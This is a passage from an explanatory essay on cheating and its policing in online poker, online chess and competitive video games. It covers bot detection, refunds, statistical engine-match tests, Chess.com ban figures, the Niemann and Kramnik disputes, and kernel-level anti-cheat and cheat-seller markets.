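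Confiscation makes a ban a stronger deterrent, but if the site keeps the money, it also gives the site a reason to tolerate bots temporarily. In the invented example, bots reduce the rake from $600 to $450 and their operators withdraw $350. If the site instead confiscated and kept half of that $350, it would collect $625, more than it would have earned with no bots, so it would do best to let bots win for a while and then ban them.

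Refunds remove that temptation. If the site returns the $175 to the players who lost it, its revenue stays at $450 plus any rake those players generate by playing again, so it still has reason to keep bots out. A public commitment to refund victims also gives players a reason to report suspicious accounts and to keep depositing after a scandal, and those who receive refunds learn that the site has caught someone. The site has a record of every hand, so it can work out how much each player lost to the banned account.

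The drawback of refunds is that customers who receive them learn they were playing against a cheat. A site that bans bots quietly can avoid revealing this, at least until customers start counting the bots themselves.

In June 2025 a WPT Global customer wrote on the poker forum Two Plus Two that he had spent four months collecting evidence on more than 130 suspected bots and sending it to the site's security team. Brzozowski (2025), in *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy*, reports that the site eventually banned many of the accounts and confiscated their funds. WPT Global acknowledged the customer's reports and paid him an "integrity reward" of about $3.85 per bot, or roughly $500 in total. It didn't reimburse his losses or tell him how many accounts it had banned.

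The site did act on the evidence, and the bans suggest that much of it was sound. But it got four months of detection work for $500. Few other players will volunteer for that amount, and those who learn that the site took the bots' money without repaying the victim may play elsewhere.

A scandal in the autumn of 2026, which involved malware rather than AI, showed how differently sites can treat victims. Attackers gained access to players' screens and could see their hole cards. They allegedly targeted around 30 high-stakes players, one of whom estimated he had lost between $100,000 and $200,000, including $60,000 in 15 minutes. Richards (2026), in *Superuser Scandal*, reports that two sites had received warnings about one of the accounts involved. One of them banned the account, confiscated $100,000 and refunded the cheated players. Conneller (2026), in *Online Poker Cheating Scandal May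 Have Cost Players Up to $4M*, reports that another site, Americas Cardroom, refused to give refunds.

A site has an argument for not compensating a player when the security failure was on the player's own computer. If it always paid, it would be insuring players against malware, and some might become careless or invent claims. The argument is much weaker when the site has confiscated the money from the cheat, or when the losses came after someone had warned the site about the account. It is weaker still for bots, because players can protect themselves from bots only by leaving.

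Regulators can make confiscations harder to hide. The Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Administrative Clarification Regarding Player Funds Confiscations* (2024) requires licensed operators to report money they confiscate for fraud as an adjustment to revenue and pay tax on it. Officials therefore see the total each month, even if players don't.

### When the house wants the bots

Outside the large public sites, some operators have wanted bots at their tables. The history of one bot business shows how that demand grew. *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) traced many of the best commercial bots to a group of mathematics students in Siberia. Their program, "the brain", beat entries from leading universities at a computer poker contest in 2012 and 2013. The group first ran it with friends, then, as Bot Farm Corporation, supplied it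 to other operators for a share of their winnings, and eventually sold it to anyone who would pay.

Bloomberg's account of the sites' response fits the deposit argument. After customers who kept losing "in robotic fashion" complained, the sites realised that this would hurt their business and began using technology to remove the bots. The bots' makers adapted each time.

The group later founded a company, Deeplay, to sell bots to poker operators, including private clubs. A private club runs its games through an app and sets its own rules. Agents often recruit the players and handle deposits and payouts outside the app, in return for part of the rake. Chellel found that some clubs were inviting "liquidity bots" to keep their tables busy. Deeplay's founders told him they now wanted to help save the game, for example by matching hobbyists with opponents of similar ability.

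By the deposit argument, an agent has much less reason to resist bots than a large site does. The agent earns a share of today's rake, has little invested in the club's reputation and can move his players to another club if the first one empties. If the club or its agents also own the bots, the same argument becomes a reason to allow them. In the earlier example, an operator that collected both the $450 in rake and the bots' $350 in winnings would have $800 of every $1,000 deposited, compared with $600 in an honest game. A bot that the club has invited doesn't break the club's rules, but the club deceives the other players by letting them think they are facing people.

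A public site with weak oversight or weak detection can reach a similar state. QQPK, which mainly serves Asian markets, first appeared in the industry's tracking databases in April 2026. In October an anonymous analyst examined three months of its tournaments and concluded that bots had played about 17.5 million of 24 million player-hands, or more than 70%. The analyst published a list of 11,469 suspected accounts so others could check the work, according to *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026), which relays a report by the news site Deadspin.

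A fair amount of evidence supports this anonymous analysis. Hundreds of the accounts had names that followed identical templates. The same filters flagged nobody when the analyst applied them to a similar number of tournament hands from PokerStars. Much looser filters flagged three players, who looked like ordinary hobbyists. Forum users had already identified 2,587 suspicious accounts on QQPK in a separate investigation, although they didn't claim to have proof that the operator was involved.

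QQPK hasn't denied that there were bots on its site. It banned 724 accounts three days before the analyst published the larger list, and has promised $300,000 in compensation. The site had every hand on its servers, yet it banned only about 6% as many accounts as an outsider identified. Its policing had failed, either because it couldn't find the rest or because it didn't want to.

QQPK has a gambling licence from Anjouan, an island in the Comoros, so a licence alone doesn't protect players. Protection depends more on whether the regulator checks on operators and can act against cheats itself. The Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board's *Exclusion List* (2026) includes a man who, with one other person, created or used 27 gambling accounts in other people's names. The order names him, so he can't escape it by opening a new account under an invented name. But it dates from March 2026, more than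 four years after he stopped, so operators still have to detect cheating themselves from day to day.

On the largest sites, detection seems to be keeping pace with bots. These sites depend on revenue from hobbyists who can leave, they have the data and staff to find cheats, and some of them visibly use both. The PokerStars comparison is also encouraging, though it shows only that the site didn't have many bots of the type found on QQPK. Real-time assistance is harder to judge, because a human still makes the bets and the 31 closed accounts don't show how many others remain. Card Player reports that some players avoid certain sites or have quit online poker because of bots, so bots do harm even where detection keeps pace with them.

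If the analyst is even roughly right, QQPK had failed to keep bots out by October 2026. In clubs that invite bots, nobody with the power to exclude them wants to. WPT Global falls in between. It removed bots after a customer found them, which is better than ignoring him, but it is unclear how many it would have caught on its own.

Outsiders may soon find it harder to tell these cases apart. The QQPK analysis relied on tracking software that records hands as players see them, and a coach used similar records of 32,780 hands to flag the player at the centre of the malware scandal. In October 2026 GGPoker banned such software from running alongside its own, citing security. Security is a reasonable concern after an attack through players' computers, but Deadspin points out that few people other than the operators can now examine the data. GGPoker's customers will have to rely more on what the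 company publishes.

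## Online chess

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so chess sites, unlike poker sites, don't have to tell skill from luck. They also record every move and how long it took. Stockfish, the most popular chess engine, is free to download, and at full strength it plays better than the world champion, according to Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* A site can therefore compare each move with the one the engine would have chosen. This makes engine use unusually easy to detect, although a free engine also makes it easy to cheat.

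### Comparing a player with an engine

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the best-known method for detecting cheating, which the international chess federation, FIDE, uses. It starts from a player's rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. Someone just past the beginner stage might be rated 1500, and the world's best players are rated about 2800. Regan (2025) reports in *Arbiters Corner April 2025* that a player rated near 2100 picks the chess engine's top-ranked move about 50 times in 100. Between ratings of 1400 and 2800, the figure rises only from 39 to 61. Someone who copied every move from the engine would score close to 100.

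The number of moves on which an honest player matches a chess engine varies from one set of games to the next, like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. Regan's first test, a quick screening, scores every player on that scale, where 50 is the expected score for the player's rating and the standard deviation is 5. An honest player scores 65 or more about once in 750 tries, and 70 or more about once in 30,000. FIDE's prize events produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so a few honest players will reach 70. Regan therefore uses the screening only to decide who needs a closer look.

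The full test takes account of the positions the player actually faced:

1. An engine evaluates the possible moves in each position.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely someone with the player's rating is to choose each move. Regan fitted it to in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players of similar strength.
3. Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choice, one for each position, gives the expected number of matches.
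4. The z-score measures how far the actual number is above the expected one, in standard deviations.

With r as the probability of a match in each position, Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the last step as

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / √(sum of r × (1 − r))

Suppose a 2100-rated player matches the engine on 66 of 100 moves. On the screening scale that is 3.2 standard deviations above 50, which looks suspicious. But suppose also that 40 of the positions had an obvious best move, which such a player finds 90% of the time, and that the player had a 40% chance of matching the engine in each of the other 60. The expected number of matches is then 36 + 24 = 60, with a standard deviation of about 4.2, so 66 matches is only 1.4 standard deviations above expectation, a result that about one honest player in 12 would equal or exceed.

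This issue arose in 2006, when a rival's team accused Vladimir Kramnik of cheating in a world championship match. They said more than 80% of his moves in one game matched an engine's. Regan confirmed the figure but found that many of those moves were forced and that the rest matched at a normal rate, according to ChessBase.

The z-score needed to justify a ban depends on how common cheating is. *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) works through an example with a z of 4, which is as rare among honest players as a screening score of 70. If one in-person player in 10,000 cheats, a group of 30,000 would include about three cheats and one honest player with a z of 4. The odds of guilt would be about 3 to 1, far too low to justify a ban. Regan estimates that around 2% of adults cheat online, so a group of the same size would include 600 cheats, and the odds would be 600 to 1.

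Those odds assume that the test catches every cheat. Regan argues that they would hold even if it caught only 10%, because it would also flag honest players less often. That seems wrong, because how often honest players reach a z of 4 doesn't depend on how many cheats the test catches. At a 10% catch rate, the odds would be 60 to 1, which is still strong evidence but falls short of the 100 to 1 that Regan treats as the minimum for a verdict.

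Weaker statistical evidence can be enough when other evidence supports it. For in-person games, Regan considers a z-score of 2.5 significant if an official has also found, say, a phone, but wants 5 to decide a case on statistics alone. An online site can measure how a player clicks, switches windows and spends time. If the moves and the behaviour each give a z-score of 3.5, and the two are independent, the combined score is (3.5 + 3.5)/√2, or about 4.95. Chess sites don't publish the details of their systems, as Oxera's *Computer move?* points out, so outsiders can't check how they combine such evidence.

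### Why a few engine moves are hard to prove

A player who copies every move from an engine is easy to catch. Over 25 moves, a 2100-rated player should match the engine about 12.5 times, with a standard deviation of 2.5, so matching all 25 gives a z-score of 5 after a single game. But if the engine supplies only one move per game that the player would have missed, the expected number of matches rises by one, or 0.4 standard deviations. At that rate, the average z-score takes about 100 games to reach 4, many more than a tournament has.

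Cheating on one move per game can still help a player a lot. In Keren's tests, which used engines set to play like 1500-rated humans, one well-chosen engine move per game raised the average score (a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5) from 0.51 to about 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. Humans may gain more or less. Strong players need less help because they can usually win a good position by themselves.

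Part of the problem is that Regan's z-score adds up matches with an engine's moves regardless of where in the game they fell. Turk and Polson propose a test that also uses their order to check whether a player becomes more accurate just as the positions become harder. In simulations of up to 60 games per player, it caught 98% of those who relied heavily on an engine, typically after 14 games. It caught 46% of those who used moderate help and almost none who used a little, because light use leaves little evidence in the moves for any formula to detect. The players were simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real ones.

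### What Chess.com's closures show

In July 2025, Chess.com, the largest chess site, had a fair-play team of 30 and was closing more than 100,000 accounts a month, or 0.3% of its monthly active users (TarjeiJS, *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*). Software handled 85% of the cases without a human decision. By November, that share was 90% (Korley, 2025, *Titled Review Process Explained*).

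The monthly counts go back several years. The table draws on *Chess.com Month In Review* (2019), *New Records, New Champions, New Bots* (2023), the site's *Fair Play Update* posts and three 2026 newsletters: *From Chess.com Open To Opening Repertoires, Everything's Open*, *Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com* and *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant*. Titled players hold an official title for strong play, the highest of which is grandmaster.

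| Month | Accounts closed | Titled players among them |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | 6,117 | 6 |
| September 2023 | 54,398 | 6 |
| August 2025 | 123,000 | 16 |
| November 2025 | 126,000 | 16 |
| January 2026 | 152,000 | 11 |
| March 2026 | 130,217 | 18 |
| May 2026 | 163,856 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 148,623 | 18 |

The site closed 27 times as many accounts in May 2026 as in August 2019. A rise in bans doesn't show whether cheating has spread, and the site has also gained users. The figures count accounts rather than people. Nearly 40% of the accounts closed in mid-2025 were at most two weeks old, and some of these probably belonged to cheats the site had already banned.

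Chess.com's closure percentages are also hard to compare over time. According to its January 2026 *Fair Play Update*, the site closed the accounts of 0.52% of active users that month, up from 0.48% in December. The rate was 0.3% in mid-2025, but the real increase since then was probably smaller than these figures suggest. 100,000 closures at 0.3% implies about 33 million active users, while 152,000 at 0.52% implies only 29 million, even though the site was growing. Chess.com probably counted active users differently in the two cases or rounded heavily.

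Chess.com also created more than 1.2 million fair-play reports that January, about eight for each closure. A report can be the site's own analysis of someone's games, so the ratio doesn't mean that seven in eight accusations were false. Most closures result from the site's own checks. Reports from players lead to thousands more closures each month, according to the March *Fair Play Update*.

Two other figures are more informative about whether detection is keeping up. By mid-2025 the median closed account had played 52 games, 17% fewer than in December 2024. Chess.com also refunds the rating points that players lost to cheats. It refunded 311 points per closed account in March 2026, 313 in May and 310 in June. This number should rise if cheats are lasting longer before the site catches them, but it has barely moved. Both figures leave out the cheats who are still playing.

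Wrongful bans are hard to assess. Chess.com closed about 314,000 accounts in the first three months of 2025. In the same period it reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or roughly 56, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. The low success rate could mean that very few bans were wrong, but Chess.com decides the appeals itself, and an honest player has no obvious way to prove that a good move was their own.

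### Why chess sites pay for policing

Chess.com earns money from subscriptions and advertising, and both depend on people coming back to play. It had 9.7 million users a day in the first quarter of 2026, according to *The Board Report* (2026). A cheat who plays 52 games before the site closes the account meets up to 52 opponents. If 52 different people faced the cheat, 2% of them quit because of the cheating, and each was worth as much to the site as the cheat, the site loses more than the cheat would bring in. Many closed accounts are only days old, so their owners have probably paid little or nothing.

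Chess.com can also compensate victims with rating points, which cost it nothing, whereas a poker site that refunds a cheated player gives up money it could have kept.

Lichess, a rival site without the profit motive, offers a test of this explanation. It is a charity that shows no advertisements and relies on donations, and its record month, December 2025, brought in just over $80,000. It still polices cheating. In 2025 it received 185,997 reports of cheating and took 191,508 fair-play actions, according to its *End of Year Update 2025*. It pays 12 of its more than 100 moderators, and the rest are volunteers.

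Relative to its size, Lichess seems to police cheating about as much as Chess.com. Keren puts Lichess's public database at roughly 100 million new games a month, so its fair-play actions come to about 160 per million games. Chess.com closed 412,200 accounts in the first quarter of 2026, when 2.6 billion games were played, which is also about 160 per million. The match is partly a coincidence, because the Lichess figure includes other offences, such as losing on purpose to lower one's rating, and the Lichess database covers only rated games. But the comparison makes it hard to argue that only a company with subscriptions to protect will police cheating.

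Both sites depend entirely on honest players for support, whether as customers, donors or volunteers, and both can use software for most of the policing. Chess.com's users can also switch to Lichess in minutes, for free. This is the kind of competition that the optimists about self-policing have in mind.

In ordinary play, the race between cheats and detection therefore looks stable. Cheats win only rating points, the site catches the careless ones within a few dozen games, and honest users do not seem to be leaving. Chess.com's daily users rose by 18% in the year to early 2026. That growth could hide some departures, but it would be unlikely if players thought most of their opponents were cheating.

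The weak point is that a banned player can easily open a new account. Chess.com signed up 14.9 million new accounts in the first quarter of 2026. It checks new accounts more often than old ones, looking at more than 100 factors. In 2025 it also considered making newcomers play mainly against one another at first. This would be a mild form of the dues that Friedman and Resnick described, with the drawback they predicted, since honest newcomers would wait longer for a game and meet more cheats.

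### Cheating for prize money

Titled Tuesday is Chess.com's weekly tournament for titled players, with cash prizes. Top players have argued for years about how many entrants cheat. In July 2024 the site's fair-play team published an estimate for the year to March 2024. TarjeiJS summarises it in *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*.

The team estimated how well each player should have done, then looked for players who did much better. Some honest players will do so by luck, so the team counted only those beyond the number expected from luck. For example, if luck alone would lead 20 of 400 players to overperform and 26 do, the extra six suggest that about 1.5% cheated. The team's actual estimates of the cheating rate were almost always below 2% but usually above zero.

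The team also compared overperformance with its own bans. Of the 674 players who overperformed at least once, 3.6% later had their accounts closed for cheating in Titled Tuesday, compared with 0.7% of the 3,666 who never overperformed. Most overperformers were not banned, but they were about five times as likely to be banned as the other players.

The percentages work out to about 24 banned players in the first group and 26 in the second, so roughly half of the cheats the team caught had never stood out by their results. A count of surplus overperformance can easily miss such players, so the true rate may be higher than the estimate. The fivefold difference may also partly reflect the team's closer attention to players with unusually good results.

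Chess.com demands far more certainty before closing a titled player's account than before closing anyone else's. A committee of eight analysts reviews these cases, and the site closes an account only if all eight vote for "conclusive cheating". This protects people whose careers are at stake, but it must let some cheats go. If each analyst had a 90% chance of recognising a particular cheat, and they judged independently, all eight would recognise the cheat only 43% of the time. In practice they study the same evidence and discuss the hardest cases, so they probably agree more often than that.

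Chess.com used to close most titled players' accounts privately when it caught them cheating. Since July 2024, it has publicly marked the accounts of titled players who cheat in a prize event or cheat again after a second chance, unless they are under 18. *Fair Play Titled Player Closure Process* attributes the change to the higher stakes of online prize events. As in poker, public exposure deters professionals because it threatens their careers.

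Chess.com made a larger change in September 2025, when it required everyone in its prize events to run Proctor, a program that monitors them while they play. The rule affected more than 400 players in each Titled Tuesday. Proctor supplies evidence that doesn't depend on the quality of the moves, which a case based on one or two engine moves otherwise lacks.

Chess.com says Proctor has worked. *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events*, from December 2025, reports that closures of titled players' accounts for cheating in prize events fell by half. Since June, the site had found only one case of engine use while running Proctor, and that was before the program became compulsory. Seven of the prize-event closures came from events that did not use Proctor. According to November's *Fair Play Update*, the site closed the accounts of 16 titled players that month, all but a couple of them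 for cheating in ordinary games.

Deterrence is the more likely explanation for the fall in closures, because Chess.com was watching more closely than before and still found less cheating, but cheats could also have learned to fool Proctor. All of these figures come from Chess.com, which makes Proctor and sells the events. Test accounts that cheat on purpose would give better evidence if Chess.com published how many went undetected.

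Some titled players still cheat. Chess.com closed 20 of their accounts in May 2026 and 18 in June, about as many as before Proctor. The site says it is finding more cases in ordinary play because its analysts now have more time to check those games. That is plausible, since ordinary games offer no prize money to attract people whom Proctor has shut out of tournaments.

Policing cheating also causes problems for honest players. In early 2026 the grandmasters Fabiano Caruana and Raunak Sadhwani complained publicly that they had received no points for a round of a Chess.com tournament after the system treated them as absent. The site changed its rules so that disconnected players in titled prize events stay in the draw for the next round, according to *State of Chess*. Chess.com's chief chess officer, Danny Rensch, said that many of the faults players blamed on Proctor came from their own connections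 or devices.

Chess.com has good reason to accept such complaints. *State Of Chess* (2025) reports that it relaunched Titled Tuesday in September 2025 as a weekly show for fans, with a route to the Esports World Cup. Viewers watched 3.9 million hours of its broadcasts in early 2026. Others also depend on Chess.com's policing. In January it hosted an online qualifier for a $300,000 world championship, and players in the main stage had to use Proctor, according to FIDE. A proven cheat in such an event would damage a product that Chess.com sells to viewers, sponsors and federations.

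Platforms have the strongest incentive to police prize events, but players also have the strongest incentive to cheat in them. Cheating in these events is hard to detect statistically because the players are good enough to need little help and a tournament provides few games to analyse. Proctor seems to have shifted the balance towards detection. With only about a year of results, nearly all from one company, it is too early to call the balance between cheating and detection stable.

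### The cost of an accusation

In September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to the 19-year-old grandmaster Hans Niemann at a tournament in St. Louis and then withdrew from it. Many people took his withdrawal as an accusation of cheating. Chess.com investigated Niemann's online games and reported that he had probably cheated in more than 100 of them, some for prize money. It banned him and removed him from an event with a $1 million prize fund, according to Front Office Sports.

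The St. Louis organisers asked Regan to examine Niemann's play in person, and he found it normal for someone of Niemann's rating. That finding is compatible with Chess.com's report, because cheating online doesn't prove cheating at the board. Niemann sued, and according to TIME, Regan complained that the lawsuit had stretched his words to suggest he disagreed with the report, which he largely endorsed. The parties settled in August 2023, and Chess.com let Niemann play again.

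A platform that publicly accuses a well-known player can be sued even when its evidence is strong. This risk adds to the cost of a wrongful ban and helps explain why Chess.com wants all eight votes.

An accuser who has no such procedure can badly harm honest players. Kramnik, whom Regan's analysis had helped in 2006, later became an accuser himself. From 2023 he posted statistics about named players' online results, using phrases such as "Cheating Tuesdays" and inviting readers to draw their own conclusions. FIDE's ethics commission ruled on his conduct on 3 July 2026, in *Case no. 12/2025*.

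In his defence, Kramnik said he had accused nobody. He said he had published accurate figures and asked for investigations, which FIDE and Chess.com had refused to carry out. Much of his case rested on players' streaks of unusually good results. FIDE's fair-play commission consulted several experts, who found that the streaks of one player, Hikaru Nakamura, were consistent with normal play. Regan found no evidence of cheating in the Titled Tuesday games of Nakamura or of Daniel Naroditsky, another grandmaster whom Kramnik had repeatedly singled out.

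Winning streaks are misleading evidence of cheating because people notice them after the fact. A strong player who wins 90% of his games has only about a 0.5% chance of winning the next 50 in a row. But over 20,000 games he should have about ten streaks at least that long, and anyone searching his record will find them.

The three-member panel ruled on how Kramnik had used his method. It did not rule that the method itself was worthless, because he had never fully disclosed it. All three members found him guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. By two votes to one, they also found him guilty of six other offences, including psychological abuse, reckless accusations of cheating and failure to cooperate with the investigation. A majority cleared him of three other charges, including causing reputational harm, partly because none of the players had brought that complaint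 themselves.

The panel's chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on most of the majority's findings of guilt. He argued that publishing statistics is not an accusation, and that Kramnik had reasonable grounds for suspicion because other leading players had also expressed doubts. Caruana, for example, had said he did not respect Titled Tuesday because of unchecked cheating. The argument about statistics is weak when they appear beside a player's name under the word "cheating". The argument about reasonable suspicion is harder to dismiss, but doubts about a tournament are not evidence against any particular player.

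FIDE banned Kramnik from its competitions and from official roles in chess for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. He had 21 days to appeal. The fair-play commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. The majority found that at least one player had suffered panic attacks and withdrawn from competition. Naroditsky died in October 2025, and the commission's report mentioned his death without suggesting that the accusations had caused it.

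The panel observed that nobody else who runs a detection system publishes data on named individuals, because of the risk to those people's careers. Chess.com's report on Niemann came close to doing so, but the site usually announces a verdict without releasing the evidence. Secrecy makes its methods harder to evade and protects people who were only suspected. But players who distrust the verdicts cannot check them, and some will do their own statistics. Chess.com could answer them without naming anyone by giving outside statisticians confidential access to its cases and letting them publish its error rates.

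## Competitive video games

Chess.com requires players in its prize events to run monitoring software. Some makers of competitive video games require all players to run such software, because cheating in their games usually happens on the player's own computer and may leave little trace elsewhere. The company that makes a game usually runs the matches too, so it is the platform.

### Where the evidence is

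In shooters, where players or teams try to kill one another's characters, cheaters mostly use aimbots, which aim the player's gun, and wallhacks, which show opponents who are out of sight. A wallhack reads opponents' positions from the memory of the player's computer. The positions are there because the server, the company's computer that runs the match, has to send them slightly early so that opponents appear without delay when they come round a corner. A third kind of cheat, the pixelbot, uses computer vision to find opponents on the screen, then moves the mouse or fires for the player, so it doesn't need to read the game's memory.

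A game server can reject anything the rules make impossible, such as unlimited ammunition. It can also look for inhuman play, but someone who uses an aimbot sparingly resembles a good player, just as someone who takes one move a game from an engine resembles a good chess player. Software on the player's machine can look for the cheating program itself, however little the player uses it, but the cheater controls that machine and can tamper with whatever runs on it. Stronger defences also intrude more, so *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) assesses how much each type of defence detects and how it affects privacy and performance.

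Windows runs ordinary programs in user mode, where one program can't read another's memory without permission. Code that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, has no such restriction. A kernel-level driver is software that runs in the kernel, usually to operate a device such as a graphics card. A cheating program running in the kernel can intercept an ordinary anti-cheat program's requests and return false answers, so many games now install their own kernel-level anti-cheat drivers.

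Windows normally loads only drivers with an approved digital signature. Cheaters get around this by installing a genuine but faulty driver, often for an old accessory, and using the fault to load their own code. If they remove the driver before the game starts, an anti-cheat that starts with the game may find nothing. Riot Games, which makes the shooter Valorant and the team strategy game League of Legends, therefore designed its anti-cheat, Vanguard, to load its own driver when the computer starts. If Vanguard is still running when the game opens, no driver on its list of faulty ones was loaded beforehand.

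### Why a free game can't rely on bans

Both of Riot's games are free to play, so a banned player can start again with a new account. Riot's anti-cheat director, Phillip Koskinas, described the problem in */dev*, a retrospective he wrote as "mirageofpenguins". It appeared in August 2024, three months after Riot brought Vanguard to League of Legends. Bots played matches to build up accounts for sale. The buyers included cheaters and "boosters", who raise other players' rankings for money.

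Vanguard cut off much of this supply. Riot's servers rejected any Windows computer that wasn't running it, and it blocked the virtual machines that many bots ran on. Bot playtime in League of Legends fell from more than a million hours a day to fewer than 5,000. Riot also removed 3.5 million unsold bot accounts. The bots used server time and probably brought in little revenue, so Riot had a financial reason to remove them apart from the harm to honest players.

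Riot began to ban computers as well as accounts. Vanguard records identifying features of a player's hardware, so a cheater who opens a new account on a banned machine risks another ban. Suppose a cheater plays 90 games a month and pays $5 for each account. Before Vanguard, Riot took about 45 games to ban a cheater, so he would need two accounts a month, which would cost $10. After Vanguard, it took fewer than ten games, so he would need at least nine accounts, which would cost at least $45. If each ban also forced him to replace a $100 part, he would pay at least $945 a month.

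In those three months Riot banned more than 175,000 accounts for cheating, and the share of ranked games with a cheater fell to one in 200. mirageofpenguins counted fewer than one false positive per 10,000 bans. That would be fewer than 18 accounts, but as with Chess.com's appeals, the count includes only mistakes that the company recognised and reversed.

Koskinas concedes in *Vanguard hits new 'Bans-Per-Second' record* (2025) that no ban from Valorant, even a hardware ban, is permanent, and that a determined cheat will get back in. Bans last longest in South Korea, where players must supply a national identity number, so a banned cheat has to buy a new identity. This is close to the once-only identifier that Friedman and Resnick proposed, but has the drawback of giving a state-issued number to a games company.

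Riot could sometimes ban cheaters sooner, but it delays and disguises its response because the software's maker could learn from an immediate one what gave the software away. The median Valorant cheater it caught in 2024 completed six games. Cheaters who expect a quick ban, however, cheat as blatantly as they can in the few games they have. In January 2025 Riot announced that it would restore the ranking points that cheaters' victims lost. This costs Riot nothing, just as it costs Chess.com nothing.

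Riot's holiday break at the end of 2024 suggests that Vanguard keeps cheating down only while people keep updating it. The company releases no updates during the break, and cheating spread. In Brazil, where pixelbots are popular, the share of ranked Valorant games with a cheater briefly reached 10%. After the staff returned, they banned almost seven accounts a minute over one long weekend, and the global share fell back below 1%.

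By June 2026, cheats appeared in about 0.7% of ranked PC games across the two titles, according to Koskinas in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*. At that rate, a player has about an even chance of meeting a detected cheat within 100 games. When cheating peaked in Brazil, a player had the same chance within seven games. Bots also persist, and Riot banned 40,000 of them from Valorant in six months, according to Shrivastava (2025) in *Riot Games releases Valorant update with Replay system for PC*.

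### What cheats pay

All of those figures come from Riot and cover only the cheats it has identified. The price of cheating software is a more independent measure. *Anti-Cheat* (Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the University of Birmingham, examined 80 websites, mostly in Europe and North America, that sell such software. Subscriptions cost between $10 and $240 a month. The sites were professional, with card payments, customer reviews and usually a page showing which programs currently worked.

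The sites don't publish their sales, so the team estimated them:

Monthly revenue = monthly visits × share of visits that end in a purchase × average monthly price

The researchers assumed that 0.7% to 4% of visits led to a sale, a standard range for online shops. The busiest site, Engine Owning, had about 510,000 visits a month and an average price of $13.80, which gives revenue of $49,000 to $281,000 a month. The estimate for all 80 sites together was $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year, from 30,000 to 174,000 customers a month. Even the upper figures may be too low. Payment records from a lawsuit showed that one site had sold 5,848 programs for a single game over 19 months, while the formula gave at most 3,699.

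Collins and colleagues then ran 14 tests of their own against 11 shooters. They altered game files, injected code and tried to load drivers, and ranked the games by how well the anti-cheat stopped or punished each attempt. For 37 days they also recorded how often the programs on nine of the sites were working. Some of the results were:

| Game | Where its anti-cheat runs | Strength of defences, out of 11 games | Average time that cheating software worked |
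|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 1st | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 2nd | 70% |
| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 4th | 83% |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 6th | 74% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | Joint 9th | 86% |
| Battlefield 1 | Mainly the server | 11th | 98% |

Cheating software cost more for games with better defences. The correlation between price and the strength of the defences was 0.95 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). This makes sense if sellers have to pay programmers to keep finding new ways in. A game's popularity doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because price had almost no correlation with the number of players (−0.10). Eleven games are too few to rule out every other explanation, though. For example, people may also pay more to cheat in a game where cheating is rare.

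The price of cheats reflects the programs the platform has failed to stop, unlike a count of bans, but it needs adjusting for downtime. A $60 monthly subscription costs $120 for a month of working use if the cheat works half the time, and $70 if it works 86% of the time.

Overwatch 2 shows that a game can make cheating more expensive without running anti-cheat software in the kernel. Its user-mode anti-cheat did better in the tests than the kernel drivers of Apex Legends and Call of Duty: Warzone, partly because it banned players for lesser offences and required a new phone number for every account.

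Games companies have also tried to put sellers of cheating software out of business. Selling it is a crime in South Korea and China but not in most other countries, so the companies usually sue for copyright infringement, arguing that the software is an unauthorised adaptation of the game. A German court rejected this argument when Blizzard, the maker of Overwatch, sued a seller called Bossland. Blizzard then won $8 million in the United States, where Bossland didn't defend itself, and Bossland shut down.

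Bungie, the maker of Destiny 2, won $6.7 million from Lavi Cheats, though a different judge initially dismissed a similar claim against Aim Junkies. When Collins and colleagues checked the sites Bungie had sued, only one still offered a cheat program for Destiny 2, but all of them still sold cheats for other companies' games. The lawsuits seem to have protected Bungie but not other game companies.

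### Valve's lighter approach

Valve's anti-cheat for Counter-Strike 2 runs in user mode, so it needs less access to players' computers than Riot's does. It blocked only the simplest attacks in the Birmingham tests. Those tests did not cover Valve's server-side detection, but if that detection compensated for the weakness, cheat sellers' status pages should have shown more of their Counter-Strike programs out of action than they did.

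Counter-Strike players who want stricter policing can use FACEIT, an outside company that runs matches on its own servers, sells subscriptions and requires players to install its anti-cheat driver. They can therefore choose between more privacy and less cheating, a choice Valorant's players don't have. Valve loses little when players move to FACEIT to escape cheating, because they still play its game and can still buy its virtual items. This weakens Valve's incentive to improve its own policing. FACEIT, by contrast, would lose one of its main attractions if cheating became common there.

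The biggest professional tournaments rely less on either system. The finals usually take place in a venue, on computers that the organiser supplies and referees watch, so players have few chances to install anything. Other kinds of cheating still occur. In September 2020 the Esports Integrity Commission, an industry body, sanctioned 37 Counter-Strike coaches for abusing a bug. A coach could normally watch a match only from his own players' viewpoints, but the bug sometimes left his camera fixed over another part of the map, where he could see opponents and warn his team. A scan of the players' machines would have found nothing, because nobody had installed forbidden software. Investigators found the abuse by reviewing recordings of old matches.

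### Whether cheating drives players away

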